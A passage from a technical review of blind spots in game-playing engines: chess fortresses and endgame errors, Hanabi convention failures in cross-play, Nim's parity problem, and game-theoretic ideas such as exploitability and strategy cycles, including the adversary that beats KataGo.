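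AlphaZero can learn these positions if it trains on them. It solved 96% of the Penrose set after training in which half of its self-play games started from the puzzles, though it was not given the solutions. The team then held 17 positions back from training. AlphaZero solved 88% of them when they were chosen at random, because it had practised on close variants, but only 12% when they were the original Penrose position and all its variants. KataGo's training on ring positions had a similar limit.

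An opponent would find it hard to steer a game into most of these positions. In the Penrose position, for example, Black must have promoted at least two pawns to bishops, which players almost never do. The positions help find gaps in an engine's judgement, but they don't give anyone a way to beat it.

### Fortresses in tournament games

Engines sometimes reach fortresses in normal play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. At one point, after searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated its advantage at 7 pawns. For more than 100 moves, its evaluation stayed above 3 pawns, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

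A related transformer network that Monroe and Chalmers trained judged the same position much better, without any search. It put the chance of a draw at 76.3% and gave the only drawing move a prior of 92.8%.

In another game, Leela trapped White's rook behind White's own pawns and went on to win. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but did not evaluate its position as worse until several moves later. Leela's network ranked the trapping move first, with a prior of 37%. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, that prior fell to 4.76%, so the network's choice seems to have depended on the trap working.

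These games are better evidence than composed puzzles because one engine brought about a position that the other misjudged. But Monroe and Chalmers chose these two examples to illustrate the strengths of their own networks, and the games don't show that Leela could do this again.

Leela has trouble with fortresses too. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which even the best Leela network failed on some fortresses after 1 million simulations. So both families of engine misjudge fortresses, but not always the same ones, as the tournament example shows.

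### Right moves that Leela's network discards

Leela's network can also find the right move and then discard it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines the same 15-layer network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. It applies the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different move.

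The paper collected 8,648 such puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead, one that neither captures nor gives check. Look-ahead still seemed to work, since probes could read the solver's second move from the network's activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

The late layers appear to favour safety. One test of this shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the discarded solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously got right. That makes sense if caution is usually good in chess but wrong in puzzles, which often depend on a sacrifice.

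KataGo's problem with rings may have a similar cause. The important difference is that, on the discarded puzzles, the search Leela uses in self-play put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move. An opponent could therefore exploit this weakness much more easily if Leela played without search. Several Leela networks discard solutions this way, but the paper tested the cause in only one of them and did not test other engines.

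### Errors against perfect endgame tables

Researchers can measure an engine's errors exactly in positions with only a few pieces, because endgame tables give the true result of every such position. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a Lichess post by revoof, announced the first free set of these tables for seven pieces.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with perfect play in endings with three and four pieces, counting kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested two versions from one training run, one from near the start and one that was the run's best by May 2021. The table adds up their results for 20.6 million four-piece positions:

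| Leela version | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

In three-piece endings, the strong version made five mistakes without search and none with it.

A small search occasionally led to a worse move than the network's prior alone. In one ending, the prior slightly favoured the winning pawn move, but the network's value output was higher for a king move that only draws. Because of this, the search chose the king move at up to 1,600 visits. From 2,700 visits on, it searched deep enough to find the win. Another position needed about 12,000 visits. Even far longer searches did not correct KataGo's errors in some ring positions.

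*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. When each side had a rook, Stockfish failed to win seven times as often as Leela, but with a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela failed over four times as often as Stockfish. Adding a search of up to 400 positions, which was tested in four endings, greatly improved both engines' play and narrowed the gap between them.

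The study doesn't report how often both engines misplayed the same position, which would be the most direct measure of a shared blind spot. It also set Stockfish's strength to 2,850 Elo, which may have added mistakes the full engine wouldn't make.

Endings like these come up in ordinary games, so an opponent could aim for them. But the opponent would gain little, because the remaining mistakes are rare and an engine with access to the tables can look up the right move.

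### Different scores for equivalent positions

In more complicated positions, nobody knows the true result. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions instead. If an engine gives different evaluations to two positions that must have the same value, at least one of them is wrong. They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the evaluation.
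- Swapping the two sides' pieces should not change the evaluation for the player to move.
- The evaluation should stay the same after a player makes the only legal move.
- It should also stay about the same after the move the engine itself recommends.

Researchers tested Leela with 400 visits per position, on 400,000 positions from master games and 200,000 random ones without pawns. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases when the board was rotated or reflected, and in 0.03% of cases after its recommended move was played. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

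Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks. When it used its neural network and searched enough to match Leela's strength, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.8% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the check. These rates aren't directly comparable with Leela's because Stockfish more readily evaluates a position as a certain win or loss. Fluri and colleagues tested both engines on the same positions but don't say whether they failed on the same ones.

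More search helped both engines. For moves Leela recommended, differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% of cases without search to 0.2% at 400 visits and 0.03% at 3,200. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Martin and others which found that, for each position, Stockfish's contradictions disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

Fluri and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered pawnless positions to make Leela's evaluations more inconsistent. At 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling did. Of these studies, this came closest to an attack on a chess engine, but it produced artificial positions and no way to reach them in a game. The checks also miss errors that an engine makes consistently. For example, Stockfish would pass if it wrongly evaluated both a fortress and its mirror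 image as winning.

### Why chess may differ from Go

A misjudged fortress is less useful to an opponent than a misjudged ring. Capturing a large ring usually wins a game of Go, while a fortress only gives a draw to a player who would otherwise lose. To win, the opponent also needs the engine to take risks in a position it wrongly evaluates as winning. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2008 game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, this way. Nakamura blocked the position and offered sacrifices, and Rybka pushed too hard for a win and lost. Such wins have become rarer as engines have improved.

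Search also seems to correct errors more reliably in chess than in Go. Many chess mistakes lead to checkmate or a loss of material within a few moves, and Stockfish's alpha-beta search is good at finding these. The ring attack on Go engines takes many more moves to succeed. Fortresses are an exception in chess because nothing decisive happens in them, so looking further ahead reveals little. Endgame tables cover only positions with few pieces left, so they don't help with the Penrose position, which has 17 pieces including pawns.

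Chess also has two families of strong engines that search differently. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new transformer design added over 100 Elo points to Leela, and that versions using it beat Stockfish in major tournaments. Leela and Stockfish therefore each regularly face a strong opponent that evaluates positions differently, and their developers can study the losses. One programmer has also built Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, but it solved only one more position in the Penrose set than Stockfish 15. The leading Go engines are more alike, so they are less likely to expose each other's mistakes.

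This protection is limited, partly because Stockfish now trains on Leela's evaluations, which may give the two engines more errors in common. Their games also consist mostly of positions that strong players would choose to enter, and such games did not expose KataGo's ring weakness.

The most direct test would be to train an adversary against a fixed Leela network, first without search and then with increasing amounts of search. The test would have to count draws as well as wins, because an adversary that could repeatedly reach fortresses from lost positions would have found a real weakness even if it never won.

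## Hanabi and Nim, where the same training ends differently

Two features of Go and chess may help separately trained engines end up alike. First, the players compete, so a sound move holds up against any opponent. Second, most positions contain visible clues to who is winning, such as extra pieces or an exposed king, which a network can learn one at a time. Hanabi, a card game, has an equally clear score, but its players cooperate. Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, is competitive but lacks these clues.

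### Why a hint can mean anything

Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and five ranks. The team builds one stack per colour in order of rank and scores a point for each card successfully played, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses one of the team's limited hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends if the team loses all three, with a score of 0 under the rules in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022).

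The rules fix what a hint literally reveals, but partners can give it an extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card. "Red" would work just as well. In self-play the program controls both players, so a chance tendency can become a convention. Suppose it plays its leftmost card slightly more often after a blue hint. Hinting blue when that card is playable then scores slightly better, so training makes the hint more common, which makes the response more rewarding. A run with another seed may start with a slight lean towards red and develop that convention instead.

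Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, reduce the problem to a game with one move. Two players choose at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table. The labels here are added to match Hanabi:

| | Partner uses convention A | Partner uses convention B | Partner takes hints literally |
|---|---|---|---|
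| **Convention A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Convention B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Literal hints** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play arrives at convention A or B by chance, since a team that shares either one scores 2. Players from two separate runs match only about half the time, so they average 0, less than the 1 point they would get from literal hints. In chess, by contrast, a network that prefers the Berlin is at no disadvantage against one that prefers 3...a6.

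### Scores with unfamiliar partners

Researchers use cross-play to test how well Hanabi agents from separate training runs play together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) helped make the game a standard test. Forkel and colleagues cite it among several papers reporting that agents trained with standard methods score well in self-play and very poorly in cross-play.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured the gap for SAD, then the strongest learning method for Hanabi. They trained 12 networks with each version of the method, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. One version also trained the networks to predict whether each card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. Another used Other-Play, the paper's own method.

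| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play without the worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods score equally well in self-play, so those scores don't show whether two runs have learned the same conventions. In one case, a SAD agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". A few such misunderstandings use up all three lives.

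The cross-play scores don't isolate the effect of the seed, because most pairs also differed in network design. SAD agents failed with every other SAD agent, including those of the same design, so different seeds alone can cause the failure. But they don't always cause it. Hu and colleagues tested a published self-play agent, chosen for its good cross-play, and it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. It may have been trained with the extra task, which encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

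### Removing the arbitrary choices

Other-Play changes the training objective so that arbitrary conventions stop paying off. Let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the expected score when the two players use strategies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, and let $\phi$ be a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, while Other-Play maximises

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\bigr]$$

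In the payoff table, the only relabelling is to swap conventions A and B. Convention A then averages $(2 - 2)/2 = 0$ and literal hints are worth 1, so Other-Play picks literal hints.

Hu and colleagues give a similar example with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each pull one, and they score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Players trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, since the tenth always scores less with the partner they trained with. Players from two separate runs therefore match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Players trained with Other-Play choose the tenth, because it is the only lever that relabelling can't swap with another, and those from separate runs reliably score 0.9.

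Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways without changing the game. In each training game, Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player. One player's "blue" may be the other's "green", so a code that depends on blue fails. A colour hint still marks the same cards, so players can still use that information.

Shuffling the colours raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. The smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while larger ones found a wider range of strategies and coordinated less well. Shuffling leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged.

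Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents and tried two methods based on models of human reasoning. None of these approaches produced high cross-play scores.

Agents that coordinate with each other also seem to coordinate better with people. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with the published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the other, and lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of games respectively. (Here the teams kept their points after losing all their lives.)

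### Cross-play results since 2025

Newer work shows that separate training runs can agree without being given the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that learns from play which relabellings leave the expected score unchanged. Agents using these relabellings coordinate much better than agents using the game's exact symmetries. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes R3D2, an agent that learned by ordinary self-play. Across three seeds, its cross-play scores were about as high as its self-play scores.

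Forkel and colleagues achieved the best cross-play result in Hanabi up to that point by changing one setting in a standard learning algorithm. Like QZero, the algorithm has an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability across several actions. Researchers usually set this bonus low. Raising it to 0.05 gave almost perfect cross-play between agents trained from different random seeds, better than methods designed for that purpose.

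The entropy bonus works by counteracting the accidental leans that grow into conventions. In the payoff table, a lean towards A makes A more rewarding, while the bonus pulls A and B back towards equal probability. Forkel and colleagues found that the bonus outweighs this effect once its weight $\alpha$ passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. At $\alpha = 1.2$, each player's probabilities settle where they satisfy QZero's rule, $\pi(a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, with $Q(a)$ now the expected payoff of action $a$ against a partner who plays the same way. This gives about 28% for each convention and 44% for literal hints. After training, the player always takes the most likely action, which is now the literal hint. Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this general type has such a threshold. Above it, idealised training that stores separate probabilities for every situation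 ends at the same strategy from any starting point.

However, the shared strategy may be bad. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced very poor play. In Hanabi, such a bonus did little harm to play, so the conflicting conventions of earlier agents came partly from how researchers had set up training, not from the game's scoring alone.

Separate teams rarely write identical code, so differences in implementation may also affect cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents on Yokai with 22 variants of the code and eight seeds per variant. They kept the 11 variants that played well enough in self-play. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.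 This suggests that varying only the seed is a reasonable test in Yokai, although a single team wrote all the variants. In Hanabi, the drop in cross-play with larger networks suggests that design can matter more.

### The rule that solves Nim

In Hanabi, many incompatible strategies can score well, and chance usually determines which one a program learns. In Nim, the objective determines exactly which positions are won, so two programs that mastered the game would agree about all of them, but the rule for identifying those positions is hard to learn.

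Nim starts with several heaps of counters. The players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To tell who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and combine them with XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 in each column with an odd number of ones and 0 in the rest. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

```
3     0 1 1
4     1 0 0
5     1 0 1
-----------
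XOR   0 1 0   = 2
```

A position is lost for the player to move exactly when the XOR is 0. Here it is 2, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which gives $1 \oplus 4 \oplus 5 = 0$. If the opponent then reduces the 5 to 2, the XOR becomes $1 \oplus 4 \oplus 2 = 7$, and reducing the 4 to 3 brings it back to 0.

The rule works because changing one heap always changes the XOR, so every move from a zero position leads to a nonzero one, while from any nonzero position some move leads back to zero. The empty board has an XOR of 0, and the player facing it has lost.

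### AlphaZero-style training on Nim

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes training an AlphaZero-type program on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. Even the largest board has only 645,120 positions. The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly with five heaps, more slowly with six, and mostly levelled off with seven.

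The value network's accuracy fell from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which Zhou and Riis compare to guessing. These figures are hard to interpret because most Nim positions are wins for the player to move. By the XOR rule, only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are losses. If the test counted every position equally, a network that always predicted a win would also score 90% with five heaps, and about 94% with seven.

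The program's moves are clearer evidence. With seven heaps, the network's preferred move was hardly more likely to be right than a random one. At the start of the seven-heap game, it rated all moves about equally and judged every resulting position close to even. A search of more than 4 million simulations still put only about 1% of its visits on each of two winning moves. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of nine as the third winning move, but the XOR rule gives three counters.)

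Even the five-heap program had blind spots. It gave the winning first move a prior of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move takes seven counters from the last heap, it gave taking eight a prior of 97.4%. After about 4.2 million simulations, the winning move had received roughly nine visits. The value network correctly rated taking eight as bad, but the winning move's prior was too small for the search to explore it properly. In a six-heap position where the network gave its wrong choice a lower prior, the search found the winning move.

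Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in every position that can arise. Self-play mainly rewards becoming a champion. KataGo is close to being a champion at Go, but it is not an expert, because it misjudges rings of stones.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Each digit of the XOR depends on parity, or whether a count is odd or even. Suppose there is one heap of 2 and a hundred places that each hold either one counter or none. The only winning move is to remove the whole heap of 2 if the number of single counters is even, and to take one counter from that heap if it is odd. A player who sees 99 of the hundred places cannot tell which move is right, because a counter in the last place would change the answer.

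A chess network can usually estimate a position well from most of the board, and its estimates improve as it learns more features. In Nim, accounting for more heaps doesn't help until the network accounts for all of them. Self-play adds to the problem because the many mistakes in early games often cause their results to mislabel positions. Zhou and Riis report earlier work in which networks learning parity did no better than guessing when a modest share of the labels were wrong. The search then gets no useful guidance from the network and cannot produce better training data.

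Two control experiments support this explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position. With five heaps, the tables' choice of moves was about twice as accurate as the networks', so the training loop could find many of the right moves. In the other, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training. This confirms that the program worked, but the modified game is much simpler, so parity may not be the only reason for the difference.

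Parity also occurs in chess, especially in endgames where having to move is a disadvantage. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a pawn ending built to imitate a form of Nim. Its policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network evaluated both moves correctly, and Leela found the win after searching only a few positions.

### Giving the network more to work with

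*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that one class of networks can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, a size that grows only moderately with the board, and limits on their weights and thresholds. The proof uses positions like the one with a single heap of 2, where choosing the right move amounts to computing parity.

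Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, so the theorem doesn't explain their results. Riis shows that such a network could solve Nim by keeping a running XOR as it reads each heap. Zhou and Riis chose this type partly because it can represent parity in principle. Their program therefore seems to have failed mainly because training did not find a solution that the network could represent.

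Another way around the problem is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the previous XOR was 0, the current XOR depends only on the heap that changed, so the network can ignore the other heaps when calculating it. In the example above, the opponent reduced a heap from 5 to 2, and $5 \oplus 2 = 7$. The network then needs a move that reduces a heap to a size whose XOR with the old size is also 7, such as 4 to 3, since $4 \oplus 3 = 7$.

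Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples labelled with all the winning moves. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. One that also saw the previous position eventually reached 99.998%. This network learned in stages. Partway through training it was right 54% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were in the lowest binary digit of the change it made to a heap.

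A third approach plays out the position with several simple strategies and combines the results to reveal the XOR. Riis trained a network to imitate four such strategies, and the combined system correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. With only one strategy, it got 76.8% right.

In both experiments, the network learned from examples built with the known solution. The network that saw two positions also depends on the previous XOR being 0, so it can't find a winning first move from an arbitrary start. Riis leaves it to a separate study whether self-play, which provides only game results, can discover either method.

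## Why self-play fixes some outcomes and leaves others open

Separately trained Hanabi agents often fail when paired with each other, while a chess network that prefers the Berlin Defence is at no disadvantage against one that prefers 3...a6. Game theory explains this difference. It also provides guarantees about self-play, but only under conditions that no engine's training meets.

### Interchangeable equilibria

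In game theory, a strategy gives a move, or a probability for each possible move, in every position of a game. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

Suppose one training run found the equilibrium $(x, y)$ and another found $(x', y')$, where $x$ and $x'$ are strategies for the first player. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, proves that equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are exactly those that guarantee a player the game's value $v$ against any opponent. Write $u$ for the first player's average result. Then

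$$u(x, y') \ge v \quad \text{because } x \text{ guarantees the first player at least } v,$$
$$u(x, y') \le v \quad \text{because } y' \text{ holds the first player to at most } v.$$

The result is therefore exactly $v$, the same as within each run. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, named this property interchangeability. A player could toss a coin before each game to choose between $x$ and $x'$, and the result would still be $v$ on average.

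Nash also gives a cooperative game without this property. Two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and −10 if they don't:

$$u(A, A) = u(B, B) = 1,$$
$$u(A, B) = u(B, A) = -10.$$

Both matching pairs are equilibria, but pairing a player from one with a player from the other gives the worst result. The same happens when two Hanabi agents have learned conflicting conventions. Hu and colleagues point out that if self-play converges in a cooperative game, it reaches an equilibrium, though possibly a poor one.

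Two equilibrium strategies can be interchangeable and still choose different moves. If perfect chess is a draw, a strategy that always draws is an equilibrium strategy even if it passes up every chance to win. It can also misplay any position that its own earlier moves avoid, so in Zhou and Riis's terms, an equilibrium strategy is enough to make a program a champion but not an expert. A player who used $x$ for the opening and $x'$ for the rest of the game could lose, because the opening might lead to a position that $x'$ would have avoided and may misplay.

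### What fictitious play guarantees

The classic guarantee concerns fictitious play, a simple form of learning that George Brown introduced in 1951. Two players repeat a game, and in each round both choose the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. If $A$ is the table of the first player's payoffs and $y_t$ counts how often the opponent has chosen each option in $t$ rounds, the first player chooses

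$$i_t \in \arg\max_i \,(A y_t)_i$$

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but her proof does not cover their latest choices. In rock-paper-scissors, each player repeats one option for longer and longer runs before switching to the next. Each option's average frequency approaches one third, but at any moment a player's current choice is easy to beat.

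Convergence can also be extremely slow. Researchers measure it with the duality gap, the total the two players could still gain by switching to their best replies to each other's average strategies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap after $t$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$. Yuanhao Wang disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) with a game of ten options per player, where the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) that for every integer $k \ge 2$, some game has a gap that shrinks only as $t^{-1/k}$. Their example for $k = 8$ has 76 options per player, and halving its gap takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many rounds.

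Applying this theory to a board game means treating each complete strategy as a single option. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues calculate in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently. Robinson's theorem is therefore almost no help in estimating how long an engine would need to train.

AlphaZero-type training also differs from fictitious play in several ways:

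- **Best replies.** Each update moves the network slightly toward the result of a short search. This usually improves its play, but it doesn't find the best reply to the current opponent.
- **Averaging.** The theorem is about the average over all rounds, while AlphaZero trains on recent games and plays with its latest weights.
- **Coverage.** AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain about 1.5 billion positions if each lasts 300 moves. Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points.
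- **Capacity.** A network uses the same weights for every position, so correcting its judgement of one position can change its judgement of others.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a player is from equilibrium. Let $v_i^*$ be the game's value for the player in seat $i$, for example White. For a strategy $\pi_i$, the loss against the best possible opponent is

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

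where $\pi_{-i}$ ranges over all the opponent's strategies. Exploitability is the average over the two seats, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25. An opponent who always answers with paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. At equilibrium, exploitability is zero.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study that attacked a replica of AlphaZero, explains that nobody can calculate exploitability for Go, because finding the best reply would mean searching the whole game. A trained adversary gives a lower bound. The values for Black and White cancel out, so exploitability equals the best opponent's average result over both colours. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the maximum is 1. The ring adversary's 97.3%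 win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits then implies an exploitability of at least $0.973 - 0.027 \approx 0.95$, assuming it played both colours equally often.

KataGo is therefore close to maximally exploitable at that setting, even though it is superhuman in ordinary play. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs, which distinguishes the two programs.

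Good results against other strong engines are weak evidence that an engine is hard to exploit. In Leduc poker, a small card game, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent that lost an average of 0.72 per game to an opponent close to equilibrium. The best possible opponent would have won about 2.4 per game, slightly more than it would win from a player who acts at random. An equilibrium player protects itself against every opponent and does not target one opponent's weaknesses.

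### Ratings and cycles

Self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats the current one is better in general. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show when this holds. Let $\phi(a, b)$ be player $a$'s average result against player $b$. They prove that any such game splits into two parts:

$$\phi(a, b) = \bigl[f(a) - f(b)\bigr] + c(a, b)$$

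The transitive part depends only on the ratings $f$. The cyclic part $c$ averages to zero for each player, so a player's gains from it against some opponents are offset by losses against others. If a game is purely transitive, a player that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. Self-play in a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, can cycle through strategies forever without getting stronger.

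A simplified population of ten players consists of KataGo, the ring adversary and eight evenly matched amateurs. KataGo always beats the amateurs, the amateurs always beat the adversary, and the adversary always beats KataGo. Each player's rating is their average result against all ten players, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a game against oneself as 0. KataGo's rating is $(8 - 1)/10 = 0.7$, the adversary's is −0.7, and each amateur's is 0.

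| Pairing | Actual result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo against an amateur | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| An amateur against the adversary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| KataGo against the adversary | −1 | 1.4 | −2.4 |

The ratings describe most games well but predict the wrong winner when KataGo meets the adversary. If the population had only one amateur, all three ratings would be zero and the whole game would be cyclic. How much of the game counts as cyclic therefore depends on which players are in the population.

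Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In Go, people had played KataGo for years, but nobody could observe the full cycle until researchers trained the adversary that completed it.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, if height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles at that skill level. The shape is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in circles, and narrow at the top, where nearly everything depends on skill. It is also narrow at the bottom, among players who try to lose.

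Go provably contains long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Two players can each fill half of the board in any order without capturing anything. There are about $2^{1000}$ such orders, so each strategy can use its order to signal an identity number. Both players then look up in a fixed table which of them is supposed to win, and the other deliberately loses. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are all weak because they lose on purpose.

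The evidence that the top is narrow comes from experiments on small games, including Go on a 3×3 board; the proof doesn't establish this. For each game, the team created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs with different settings and seeds. They then sorted the players by Nash clustering, which finds an equilibrium of the table of results, puts the players who appear in it into the first cluster, removes them and repeats the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at intermediate strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest players.

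Human games show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycles among Lichess players with middling ratings, and *JiangJun* (2023) found the same in over 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The Lichess peak coincided with the most common ratings, so part of it might come from having more players to compare there.

None of these samples included a player trained to exploit a strong one, as the ring adversary was.

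### Whether the KataGo loop refutes it

Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the hypothesis, which would imply that games between very strong players are mostly transitive. They deliberately looked for a loop and found one: their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A stronger player than KataGo would also beat amateurs, so the adversary must win by exploiting a specific weakness.

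The loop is a serious problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which players fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. The adversary beats KataGo, an amateur beats the adversary, and KataGo beats the amateur. No player can be in a lower layer than someone they beat, so all three must share a layer, and a layer that contains both an ordinary amateur and a superhuman engine is of little use for describing skill.

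Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games do not divide so neatly, so they use Nash clusters. But the clusters give an odd result here too. If each of the eight amateurs also beats every weaker amateur, the first cluster consists of KataGo, the adversary and the best amateur. The other seven amateurs fall into lower clusters, even though each beats the adversary.

The hypothesis still holds at the very top, for players at equilibrium. No opponent can beat an equilibrium player on average over both colours, so such a player can't be part of a cycle. It is unclear how close to equilibrium a player must be before cycles become rare. Measured by exploitability, KataGo is far from equilibrium. The loop therefore doesn't show what happens close to perfect play, but it refutes the practical assumption that a superhuman engine must already play at that level.

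One loop also doesn't show how common loops are among strong engines. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round experiment, each defended network kept beating the earlier adversaries, which is more like steady progress than a loop. Training on games from every earlier round probably helped. Czarnecki and colleagues say that loops may trouble learning algorithms more than people, because an algorithm can find a strategy that beats its assigned opponents but is otherwise very weak.

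### Positions that give no correcting signal

Exploitability covers every position an opponent can bring about, while training covers only the positions that self-play produces. If $d(s)$ is the share of training positions of type $s$, and $\ell_\theta(s)$ is the network's average loss on them, training reduces

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

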